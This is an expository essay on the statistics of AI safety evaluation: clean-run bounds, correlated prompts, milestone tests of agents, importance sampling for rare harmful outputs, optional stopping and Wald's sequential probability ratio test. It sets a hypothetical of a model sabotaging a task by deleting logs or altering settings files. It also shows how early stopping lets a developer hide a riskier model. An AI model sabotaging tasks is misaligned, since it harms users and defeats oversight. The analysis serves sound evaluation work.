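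The table helps explain why a clean result can outweigh an observed failure, which Kaur presents as a surprising point in favor of benchmarks. At an elevated rate of 1%, an evaluator should expect about five hits in 520 samples, so a single hit is itself evidence for the lower rate. Only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27% does a single hit favor the elevated rate and the clean result still outweigh it. These comparisons concern how often the behavior occurs. As Kaur notes, a clean run is almost no evidence that the model can't produce it at all.

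Kaur then examined eight existing test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 samples needed to exclude a rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to exclude 0.1%. A model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time would produce none on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. The suites are worse for comparing models. If one model's rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference is between 15% and 59%, and raising it to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

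These figures depend only on the number of items and an assumed rate, so they don't measure the suites' quality. Two of the eight suites don't measure harmful output in the ordinary sense. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts to find models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

### What counts as one sample

All these limits assume independent samples, and published results often don't report how many samples were independent. Kaur applies a standard correction for prompts written in families. If each family has 25 prompts and the correlation within a family is 0.1, then 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

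Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how the count can become unclear. It reports 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers drew five responses to each prompt. The share of prompts that led to harm is therefore between about 0.3% and 3.1%, but readers can't work out the share of responses, which matters more to users, from the card.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds similar differences between developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. One Anthropic result gives its total as a number of tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. A Gemini report counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and allows between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. An evaluator can't put either total into the formula for *n*. A "0%" reported without counts is even less useful, because 2 hits in 1,000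 also round to 0%.

Human red teams, who search for failures by adapting each attack to the last response, raise the same problem. An expert who makes a hundred connected attempts has completed only one trial of the procedure. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign would then shift the odds ninefold toward the model being safe. Kaur calculates that the same shift would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, the team would have to try its procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and developers rarely report doing this.

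### Tasks with several steps

When evaluators test whether an agent could carry out a long dangerous task, complete successes are usually too rare to count. They therefore divide the task into milestones, set up the situation at the start of each one, and run the agent from there a few times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every run fails, the conclusion depends heavily on what the agent loses by failing.

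Suppose the task has four milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability *p*, and it may make *B* attempts in total, each at one milestone. If the agent must start over after every failure, it needs four successes in a row, and the probability of finishing is about *Bp*⁴. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and the probability is about (*Bp*)⁴/24. The second probability grows far faster with *B*.

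Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to 2024 results in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. Those forty failures are compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success probability of up to 8.8% at every milestone. At 8.8%, the probability of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600. Such a streak could end at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the probability of finishing is at most 166/16,600, or 1%. A more exact computer search extends the 1% limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same forty failures support that limit for only 10 attempts.

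The amount of progress a failure erases matters more in long campaigns. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-milestone task in a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed test runs if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if none does. When failures erase only the progress since the last checkpoint, the most efficient plan is to divide the runs equally among the milestones in stretches the agent is still unlikely to complete, and to use very few on stretches it would almost certainly complete eventually. The evaluator has to choose the stretches and the number of runs before seeing any results.

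The calculation assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was from the prepared starting point, and the test runs can't check this. The assumption can fail if attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns the agent finds a method that always works, and otherwise it always fails. In separate tests of two milestones, the agent would pass each one 1% of the time, which suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

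### Making rare hits common

Excluding a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean samples. For rates like this, some researchers use importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution where hits are common and then corrects for the change. In its most direct form for language models, the evaluator samples from an altered, less safe version of the model and gives each hit a weight:

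weight = probability of the response under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimate is the sum of the weights of all hits divided by the number of samples. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the altered one gives one once in 10, a typical hit has a weight of 0.001. In 500 samples from the altered model, the evaluator would see about 50 hits, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no hits.

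In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built the altered models by adding a vector to the original's internal activations to make refusal less likely. They measured how often five openly available models would answer a given harmful request if someone asked it repeatedly. Plain sampling showed why this measurement was needed. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely response, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

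The weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker for rates that low, because they compared against 10,000 plain samples, which would contain no hits 37% of the time, and left out requests for which plain sampling found nothing. Some of their estimates are far too low to confirm by plain sampling. They estimate that the Phi-4 model has a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, and a 0.15% chance for a reworded version of it. If rewording can matter that much, a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate across users.

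For very low rates, the better-tested results come from much simpler models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) worked on the single-token problem that Parulekar and Liu later studied, and searched for inputs that trigger the rare token. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, using about 65,000 model runs per estimate, and checked the estimates against more than four billion plain samples. Importance sampling did better than the alternatives they tried, but it can't give a useful estimate when the search finds no input that produces the behavior.

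Both approaches need access to the model's internals, and the first also needs a suitable altered version of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically move the remaining budget toward unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report better efficiency than plain sampling on safety tasks with both small and large models.

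### When the weighted estimate merely looks stable

Stopping importance sampling once the estimate settles down can leave the estimate far too low. Suppose a model sabotages a task by deleting log files once in a million runs and by changing a settings file nine times in a million, for a total rate of 1 in 100,000. The sampling uses an altered model that deletes log files in 20% of runs but changes the settings file only once in 100,000.

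Suppose the evaluator stops when the estimated standard error falls to 10% of the estimate. That happens after about 400 samples, with around 80 hits, and nearly always all of them are log deletions. If these hits have similar weights, the evaluator will report a rate of one in a million, apparently accurate to within about 10%, when the true rate is ten times higher. There is only a 0.4% chance that the 400 samples include the other kind of sabotage, and if they do, its weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to more than 200 times the true rate. With a fixed sample size, the estimate averages out to the true rate over many repetitions, but it is far too low in almost all of them.

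Choi and Glynn (2025) analyze this pattern mathematically in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. When the altered distribution is a poor match, samples of moderate size can show a small, well-behaved variance while missing the most probable kind of hit. They warn that a stopping rule based on the estimated variance can then end sampling too early. The error may also be milder, as in an example from *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), where 1,000 weighted samples almost always underestimate the probability by about 46%.

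Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a more general objection. For any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size by which the variance rule will very probably have ended sampling, whatever the problem, although some problems need far more samples than that. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the result counts against the rule's logic but does not predict when the rule will fail. They suggest checking instead whether one sample carries a large share of the total weight. This check catches many failures, but it would miss the one in the sabotage example, where the 80 hits share the weight about equally. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample themselves.

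A better test uses hits from the original model. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate becomes reliable exactly when the weight of a typical hit drawn from the original model is small compared with *n* × *p*. In the example, nine out of ten such hits are altered settings files with a weight of 0.9, so *n* must be much larger than 90,000. Plain sampling would need *n* to be much larger than 100,000, so this altered model saves almost no samples.

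An evaluator with even a few real hits, perhaps from earlier tests or from users, can calculate their weights and see whether the altered model tends to produce the same kinds of failure. Without any hits, the evaluator can fix the number of weighted samples in advance and try several differently altered models, but the estimate will still omit any kind of failure that all of them miss. A plain clean run covers every kind of failure the grader can recognize, so its upper limit belongs in the report beside the weighted estimate, even if the limit is 0.1% and the estimate is one in a million.

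## How much does checking for significance along the way raise false positives?

For many common kinds of data, testing for significance after each batch of samples and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 19% over ten tests. The rate rises more slowly when comparing two models on a rare behavior, because the increase depends on how many samples show the behavior, not on how many are collected.

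### Why ten looks don't give 50%

Someone who tests at the 5% level and keeps sampling after every insignificant result will reject the null hypothesis if any look is significant. If ten looks used separate data, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding up the ten 5% chances gives 50%, which is too high even for separate data because it counts a series with two false positives twice.

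The true figure is lower still because each look reuses the data from all the earlier ones. With equally spaced looks, half the data in the second look were already included in the first, and nine tenths of the data in the tenth were already included in the ninth. Test statistics computed at sample sizes *m* and *n*, with *m* the smaller, have a correlation of about √(m/n), which is 0.71 for the first two looks and 0.95 for the last two. A result that was far from significant at the ninth look will therefore rarely be significant at the tenth. The second look adds about 3.3 percentage points to the false positive rate, while the tenth adds less than one.

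Statisticians argued about repeated testing for years before anyone worked out the size of the effect in detail. Mattner (2007), in *One optional observation inflates α by 100/√n per cent*, traces the question to William Feller, who raised it in 1940 while criticizing experiments on extrasensory perception. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe published tables of the error rates in 1969. They covered yes-or-no outcomes, such as hits and misses, as well as measurements that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives these figures for a test at the 5% level after every observation:

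| Number of tests | False positives, yes-or-no data | False positives, normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

Simulations agree closely with both columns. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* describes an attempt to reproduce the 1969 table for yes-or-no data. With 10,000 simulated series per entry, the false positive rate was 10.0% by 20 tests and 22.7% by 100. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a rate of 37.6% in a simulation of normal data with 100 looks.

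The rates in the yes-or-no column are lower because counts are whole numbers. An exact test on a small count usually has a false positive rate below 5%, because treating the next less extreme result as significant too would push the rate above 5%. With very few observations, no result is extreme enough to be significant, so the first few tests can't produce a false positive.

Most doctors found the tables difficult, and doctors were the people most likely to run trials with repeated tests. In *Statistics* (1974), McPherson explained the problem in two pages of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Christian Gluud and Kristian Thorlund in the James Lind Library, the note showed that ten tests raise a 5% false positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a limit of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%, provided the investigators set the number and timing of the looks beforehand. That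 limit is about twice the 0.5% they would get by dividing 5% by ten, because the looks share much of their data.

### Comparing two models hit by hit

Suppose an evaluator compares two models, A and B, whose hit rates are equal. The evaluator samples them in alternation, so each new hit is like a fair coin toss, almost equally likely to come from either model. After every hit, the evaluator runs an exact two-sided sign test at the 5% level. The test gives the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the hits have.

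The earliest possible rejection is at the sixth hit. A 5–0 split has a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, and a 6–0 split has one of 2/64, or 0.031, so 3.1% of comparisons end in a false positive at the sixth hit.

The evaluator can next stop at the ninth hit, where an 8–1 split has a p-value of 0.039. If A has eight hits and B has one, B's hit could be in any of nine positions. But if it were seventh, eighth or ninth, A would have had the first six hits and the evaluator would already have stopped. That leaves six sequences, plus six more with the models exchanged. These twelve make up 2.3% of the 512 possible sequences, which brings the total false positive rate to 5.5%.

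A 10–2 split at the twelfth hit is enough to stop. The test gets that far only if the model with two hits had its first hit within the first six overall and its second within the first nine. Of the 66 possible pairs of positions for those two hits, 33 meet both conditions. Either model could be the one with two hits, so 66 of the 4,096 possible sequences stop at this point, or 1.6%. The same counting gives the rest of the table.

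| Hits from both models | Least uneven split that is significant | Chance of a first rejection here | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 8–1 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 10–2 | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| 15 | 12–3 | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| 17 | 13–4 | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.9% | 10.7% |

A first rejection can't happen at any other point up to 20 hits. For example, a 9–1 split at ten hits is significant, but the evaluator would already have stopped at or before the 8–1 or 9–0 split that must precede it. The total at ten hits is therefore still 5.5%.

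Testing only once, at 20 hits, gives a false positive rate of 4.1%. Testing after every hit raises the rate to 10.7%. Testing only at 10 and 20 hits gives 5.4%, so infrequent checks raise the rate only slightly.

### Hits set the pace

Running the sign test after every sample gives the same false positive rate as running it after every hit, because the p-value changes only when a hit arrives. If each model has a hit rate of 0.1%, 20 hits take about 10,000 samples from each. The evaluator could therefore check the results 20,000 times and have only a 10.7% chance of a false positive. At a hit rate of 1%, the chance of a false positive reaches that level after about 1,000 samples from each model, and at 0.01% it does so after about 100,000.

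With few samples, false positives in this kind of comparison are very unlikely. If two models each show the behavior 0.1% of the time, an evaluator who takes 1,000 samples from each should expect two hits in total. The test needs at least six hits to reject, and the chance of getting that many is only 1.7%. The chance of a false positive is about 0.05%. But with so few samples, the test is also nearly useless for finding real differences. In the running example, one model gave 3 hits in 1,000 samples. Even if a second model gave none in 1,000, the p-value would be 0.25.

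Repeated checks raise false positives much more when the outcome is common. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) studied leaderboards, which rank AI models by their average scores on a shared set of test questions. They simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times. Methods designed to limit the chance of making any false claim about the ranking to 5% per run made at least one in 30% to 51% of runs. The researchers note that evaluators tend to stop when the ranking looks clear, which is often because of a chance fluctuation.

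Repeated checking also quickly raises the false positive rate of tests against a fixed limit, even when the behavior is rare. The third evaluator in the running example tested after every 100 samples whether the hit rate was above 1 in 2,000. At the first look, a single hit is significant (p = 0.049). At 200 to 700 samples, significance requires two hits, and at 800 to 1,600 it requires three. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 2,000, the evaluator has a 4.9% chance of a false positive at the first look and an 8.6% chance of at least one by the tenth.

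That evaluator stopped at the tenth look with 3 hits in 1,000 and a p-value of 0.014. Someone who had planned only one test, at 1,000 samples, would have had a 1.4% chance of a false positive, about a sixth of the third evaluator's chance. If the third evaluator were willing to continue to 5,000 samples, their chance would rise to about 15%.

More than half of the 8.6% comes from the first look, when one unlucky sample decides the result. Skipping only that look would cut the figure to about 5%. The sign test guards against this because it needs at least six hits, but a test against a very low limit has no such protection unless the evaluator sets a minimum number of samples.

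### Just a few more samples

Even one extra test raises the false positive rate, though many researchers who would never test a hundred times see no harm in adding a little data to a result that is almost significant. Simmons and colleagues simulated this with normally distributed measurements and no real effect. In their simulation, a researcher collected 20 observations in each of two groups and tested for a difference. If the result wasn't significant, the researcher added 10 to each group and tested once more. The second test raised the false positive rate to 7.7%.

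They also simulated researchers who kept adding observations until the result was significant or each group had 50.

| Observations added to each group between tests | First test at 10 per group | First test at 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 10.4% |

Starting to check later and checking less often both reduce false positives, but even the most restrained of these researchers had a false positive rate twice the nominal one. Simmons and colleagues wrote that many of the scientists they talked to believed checking along the way had a trivial effect.

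Other kinds of flexibility raise the false positive rate further. When the researcher who added 10 observations could also choose between two correlated outcome measures or their average, the rate rose from 7.7% to 14.4%. An evaluator who can choose between two graders after seeing the results has similar flexibility.

Mattner worked out the smallest case, in which an experimenter plans *n* observations and allows one more if the result isn't significant. The false positive rate rises by roughly 100/√n per cent of its value. For a one-sided 5% test with 100 planned observations, it rises from 5% to about 5.4%. The formula doesn't cover tests on counts, but the comparison of two models shows a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator plans one sign test at 20 hits and gets 14–6, which has a p-value of 0.12. If the next three hits all come from the leading model, the split becomes 17–6 and the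 p-value falls to 0.035. Allowing those three extra hits raises the false positive rate from 4.1% to 5.1%.

Many early false positives would disappear if the evaluator kept sampling. Suppose two models have equal rates and the first six hits all come from A. At 20 total hits, there is a 79% chance that the difference will no longer be significant. If A's rate is three times B's, the chance is only 11%. Continuing to sample is therefore a good way to distinguish luck from a real difference, but if each model produces a hit in 0.1% of samples, the other 14 hits take about 7,000 more samples from each.

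### Why unlimited testing always ends in a rejection

Someone who can keep sampling and testing without limit will eventually get a significant result, even if the null hypothesis is true. Balsubramani (2020), in *p-value peeking and estimating extrema*, credits Francis Anscombe with describing this in 1954 as "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion". Ramdas and Wang imagine a scientist who waits for a p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.05 so that stopping looks less suspicious. The stricter threshold delays the false positive but doesn't prevent it.

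An evaluator who keeps collecting data and checking for significance indefinitely is bound to reject a true null eventually, because widely spaced looks are nearly independent. When the number of hits has grown a hundredfold since an earlier look, 99% of the data are new, so the earlier result has little influence on the current one. Each such look gives the test almost a fresh chance of a false positive, and the number of looks is unlimited.

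A theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm describes how this happens. When an evaluator compares two equal models, the typical gap between their hit counts after *n* hits is √n. For large *n*, the gap needed for significance at 5% is about 1.96 × √n, so it grows at the same rate as the typical gap. But according to the theorem, the largest gaps keep returning to about √(2 ln ln n) times √n. That multiplier grows without limit, so the gap will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √n, whether the evaluator chose 1.96 or 5.

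But the multiplier grows extremely slowly, from 2.3 at a million hits to 3.3 at 10¹⁰⁰. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who thought the objection "theoretical rather than practical" for this reason.

Good was right that a false positive becomes certain only after a very long time. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated surveys in which people choose between invented political candidates, with every choice made at random. They tested after every ten respondents, starting at the hundredth. By 2,500 respondents, about 35% of the surveys had produced a false positive for a single candidate trait. In a longer simulation with 1,479 looks, the figure was above 90% by 100 million respondents. No evaluator will collect that much data, but even ten looks nearly quadruple the error rate.

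### Who gains from stopping when

An outside researcher who hopes to show that a model is dangerous benefits from stopping at a striking difference, and every false positive in the comparison of two models looks striking. The least uneven significant split within 20 hits is 15–5, so a researcher who stopped at a false positive would report that one model misbehaves at least three times as often as the other, even though their rates are equal.

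Early significant results also exaggerate real differences. If A's rate is 1.5 times B's, any significant result in A's favor within the first 20 hits will overstate the ratio at least twofold. A single planned test at 20 hits would do so too, because it needs a 15–5 split to reach significance. But a researcher who tests after every hit may stop earlier, at 8–1 or 6–0, and report an even larger difference.

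A developer who hopes to show that a new model is no worse than the old one benefits from stopping while the difference is not yet significant. This is much easier than waiting for a significant result to appear by chance, because it doesn't require luck. No split of five or fewer hits is significant, however large the true difference. If the first five all come from the new model, the developer knows that a sixth could make the difference significant, and can stop at 5–0 and truthfully report a p-value of 0.06.

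Suppose the new model's hit rate for a harmful behavior is 0.3% and the old one's is 0.1%. One sign test at 20 hits, after about 5,000 samples from each model, fails to find a significant difference 38% of the time. If the developer stops early, the chance of missing this threefold increase rises to 76% at ten hits and 100% at five.

The 5% limit does not protect against this, because it applies only to false positives, and stopping early makes those rarer. Readers can see the problem if the developer reports a confidence interval as well as the p-value. If a planned five hits split 4–1, the p-value is 0.375, which is not significant, but the exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.4 to nearly 200, so the result is compatible with the new model being far worse.

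The incentives change if the developer has to show that the new model isn't dangerous, rather than just fail to find danger. Suppose the developer can release the model only after rejecting the null hypothesis that its hit rate is at least 0.1%. Stopping early with an inconclusive result then doesn't help. The developer benefits instead from testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result, as in the earlier example where three successive chances to pass raised the error rate from 5% to 9.4%.

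## How does the sequential probability ratio test choose between two rates?

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) lets an evaluator check the results after every sample and still control the error rates. The evaluator chooses two hit rates in advance, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and samples until the results are much more probable under one than under the other.

### Running the test

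The evaluator first sets an acceptable rate p₀, an unacceptable rate p₁ and two error probabilities. The false positive probability, α, is the chance of choosing p₁ when the true rate is p₀. The false negative probability, β, is the chance of choosing p₀ when the true rate is p₁. In the example below, p₀ is 0.1%, p₁ is 1%, and both error probabilities are 5%.

After each sample, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio for 1% against 0.1%. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios, so the evaluator keeps a running total that starts at zero:

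- a hit adds ln(p₁/p₀) = ln(10) = 2.303
- a miss adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.00905

The evaluator chooses the unacceptable rate when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), which is ln(19) or 2.944, and the acceptable rate when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), or −2.944. If the total is between these limits, the evaluator takes another sample.

A miss changes the total very little because misses are almost as common at 1% as at 0.1%. Without hits, the total takes 326 samples to reach the lower limit. Each hit cancels about 254 misses, so the total takes longer to get there. Reaching the upper limit takes at least two hits, and two are enough if both occur within the first 185 samples.

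| Hits so far | Decide for 0.1% at sample | Decide for 1% if the latest hit came by sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | – |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |
| 4 | 1,348 | 696 |

In the running example of 3 hits in 1,000 samples, the total is −2.11. This result is about eight times as probable at 0.1% as at 1%, which isn't enough for a decision. If no more hits came, the test would end at sample 1,092. The timing of the hits also matters. For the evaluator whose third hit came on sample 1,000, the test would have ended by sample 837, before that hit.

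A decision for 0.1% means only that a rate of 0.1% fits the results much better than a rate of 1%. After 326 clean samples, the 95% upper limit on the hit rate is still 0.91%. An evaluator who needs to exclude 0.2% has to set that as the unacceptable rate, which raises the number of clean samples needed from 326 to 2,941.

Developers can use the same test for common outcomes. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses it to check whether an AI agent still passes 90% of its trials after a change or has dropped to 80%. With a 5% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, 20 passes in a row are enough to clear the agent, and five failures in a row to fail it.

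### Why the limits control the errors

Consider every possible sequence of samples that ends in a decision for the 1% rate. Each sequence is at least 19 times as probable at 1% as at 0.1%, because the test doesn't make that decision until the ratio reaches 19. Adding up all the sequences gives

probability of deciding for 1% when the rate is 1% ≥ 19 × probability of deciding for 1% when the rate is 0.1%

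The left side can't exceed 100%, so the false positive rate can't exceed 1/19, or 5.3%. The same argument at the lower limit gives the same bound for false negatives. Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, gives the general proof and shows that the test is certain to end.

The sum includes sequences of every length, so it allows for a check after every sample. The bound still holds if an evaluator runs samples in parallel and checks only after each batch, because the ratio must still be at least 19 whenever the test decides for 1%. The bounds also cover rates below 0.1% and above 1%, because false positives become less likely as the rate falls and false negatives become less likely as it rises.

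Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's limits guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, here 10%, so one of them can be slightly above its 5% target. To guarantee both targets, the evaluator can use ln(1/α) and ln(β) as the limits. Here these are 2.996 and −2.996, and a clean run needs six more samples, or 332 in all.

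### Overshoot when hits are rare

Wald derived the limits by assuming that the total lands exactly on one of them. That is nearly true at the lower limit, because each miss moves the total by less than 0.01. But a hit moves it by 2.303, so the total usually jumps well past the upper limit, an excess that statisticians call overshoot. If the first two hits come on samples 10 and 20, the second raises the likelihood ratio from about 8 to 85, although the evaluator needed only 19.

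Overshoot makes false positives rarer than planned. An exact calculation for this design gives a false positive rate of 2.3%, less than half the target. The false negative rate is 5.1%, slightly above its target.

Overshoot also makes the usual estimate of the test's length too low. That estimate uses Wald's equation, in which the average final total equals the average change per sample times the average number of samples. At a hit rate of 0.1%, the total falls by an average of 0.00674 per sample. If it ended exactly on the lower limit 95% of the time and on the upper limit 5% of the time, its average final value would be −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.00674 gives 393 samples. At 1%, the total rises by an average of 0.01407 per sample, and the same calculation gives 188.

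The figure of 188 is much too small because it is calculated as if 1.28 hits could reach the upper limit, while a real test needs at least two. The exact averages are about 415 samples at 0.1% and 247 at 1%. *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems* (Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2022) provides formulas and R code for exact calculations of this kind, so an evaluator doesn't have to rely on Wald's approximations.

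Fischer and Ramdas propose a way to use some of the evidence that overshoot wastes. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 10 and the test will reject at 20. Another hit would take the ratio to about 100, but any value above 20 leads to the same decision. Their method counts that hit as reaching only 20, and in exchange reduces the penalty for each miss. At this point, a miss would lower the ratio by about 0.1% instead of 0.9%, so a second hit could come later and still lead to rejection. The method keeps both error rates within their targets, and in simulations it needed fewer samples than Wald's usual limits.

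### The cost compared with a fixed sample size

A fixed-sample test of the same two rates needs 628 samples, and the evaluator chooses 1% if three or more of them are hits. The evaluator can use fewer samples by stopping at the third hit. This doesn't change the error rates, because later samples can't change the result. Coad calls this a curtailed test.

| Test | False positives | False negatives | Average samples at 0.1% | Average samples at 1% |
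|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample size | 2.6% | 5.0% | 628 | 628 |
| Fixed, but stops at the third hit | 2.6% | 5.0% | 624 | 294 |
| SPRT, by Wald's approximation | 5% | 5% | 393 | 188 |
| SPRT, exact | 2.3% | 5.1% | 415 | 247 |

If the model's hit rate is 1%, stopping at the third hit provides most of the saving, and the SPRT improves on that rule by only 16%. The SPRT helps most with good models, because it can also stop early when hits are scarce. At the $200 a run assumed earlier, it would save about $42,000 on a model with a hit rate of 0.1%.

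The savings are more even across the two rates when both outcomes are common. Ramdas and Wang compare a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time, again with 5% error rates. The fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses, while the SPRT needs about 138 on average for the fair coin and 139 for the biased one. They use the stricter limits that guarantee both error rates.

A test that needs fewer samples on average can still take longer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) warns in *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) that sequential plans take much more time when each item takes long to test and many could be tested at once. If each sample is an agent task that lasts a day, an evaluator with enough computers could run all 628 samples together and finish in a day, while the SPRT would take months if it ran one sample at a time. Running the SPRT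 in batches of 50 or 100 would keep much of the saving in samples and usually take less than two weeks.

The SPRT is also a poor design for estimating the rate. Coad notes that ordinarily unbiased estimates are biased after this test. In the example, a test that stops at the second hit always has a plain ratio of hits to trials of at least 2/185, or 1.08%. When the true rate is 1%, 55% of tests stop at the second hit.

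### In what sense the test is optimal

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no test with equal or lower error rates can have a smaller average sample size than this one at either of the two named rates. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that this result is stronger than one might expect. A test that meets these error rates cannot finish sooner on average at 1%, even if it takes longer at 0.1%.

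The theorem compares tests by their actual error rates, not the planned ones. Coad gives a formula for the lowest average number of samples that any test could achieve at given error rates. For the example's error rates of 2.3% and 5.1%, the minimum at a hit rate of 1% is about 239 samples, so the SPRT's average of 247 is close to the best possible.

The theorem also assumes that samples are independent. Suppose one prompt in 50 provokes the behavior in half of its samples and the other prompts never do, so the overall hit rate is 1%. An evaluator who runs each prompt 100 times before moving to the next will have used only four prompts by sample 326. There is a 92% chance that none of the four provokes the behavior, in which case the test will decide for 0.1%. This makes the false negative rate about 92% rather than 5%.

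### Rates between the two

The test is least useful when the true rate lies between the two named rates. At about 0.39%, the average gain from hits equals the average loss from misses:

0.0039 × 2.303 ≈ 0.9961 × 0.00905

The total then has no tendency to move toward either limit, and chance alone decides which one it reaches.

| True hit rate | Chance of deciding for 1% | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
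| 0.1% | 2.3% | 415 |
| 0.3% | 27% | 538 |
| 0.39% | 44% | 532 |
| 0.5% | 62% | 484 |
| 1% | 95% | 247 |

When the true rate is 0.39%, the test chooses each of the two rates about half the time, and it takes more than twice as many samples as at 1%. Ramdas and Wang found the same pattern with a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. Their test chose each hypothesis about half the time, and the average number of tosses rose from 138 to about 235. A fixed-sample test is no more decisive at these rates. With 628 samples, it would choose 1% about 45% of the time when the true rate is 0.39%.

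How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator is indifferent between the two verdicts in that range. If 0.5% is unacceptable, the evaluator should name 0.5% as the unacceptable rate and accept that the test will need more samples. The number of samples rises quickly as the two rates get closer. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 8,600 samples when the true rate is 0.1% and about 6,900 when it is 0.2%.

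Other sequential tests are designed to avoid long runs at intermediate rates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* describes the 2-SPRT, which Gary Lorden introduced in 1976. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, calculate the test that minimizes the largest average sample size across all true rates. By the optimality theorem, such tests can't beat the SPRT at the two named rates, so the evaluator accepts longer average runs there in exchange for shorter ones at intermediate rates. These tests suit an evaluator who expects intermediate rates or needs to limit the length of an unlucky search.

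### When the budget ends the test

The SPRT has no maximum length, so an evaluator has to decide what to do if the total is still between the limits when the budget runs out. With a cap of 628 samples, the size of the fixed-sample test, the SPRT is still undecided 7.4% of the time when the true rate is 0.1%, 5.8% of the time when it is 1%, and 26% of the time when it is 0.39%.

The simplest solution is to report these tests as undecided. This can't raise either error rate, because the cap only prevents decisions that the test would have made later. Forcing a decision can raise one or both error rates.

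| If undecided after 628 samples | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Report no decision | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| Choose the rate that explains the results better | 3.2% | 6.9% |
| Always choose 0.1% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Always choose 1% | 9.6% | 4.7% |

A test undecided at this cap always has two or three hits. Two hits weakly favor a rate of 0.1%, and three weakly favor 1%. The third row is a particular risk in safety testing because a developer may treat an undecided test as permission to release the model. Doing so more than doubles the chance of releasing a model with a 1% hit rate. Blocking release after an undecided test fails more good models, but it prevents dangerous ones from being released without a decision in their favor.

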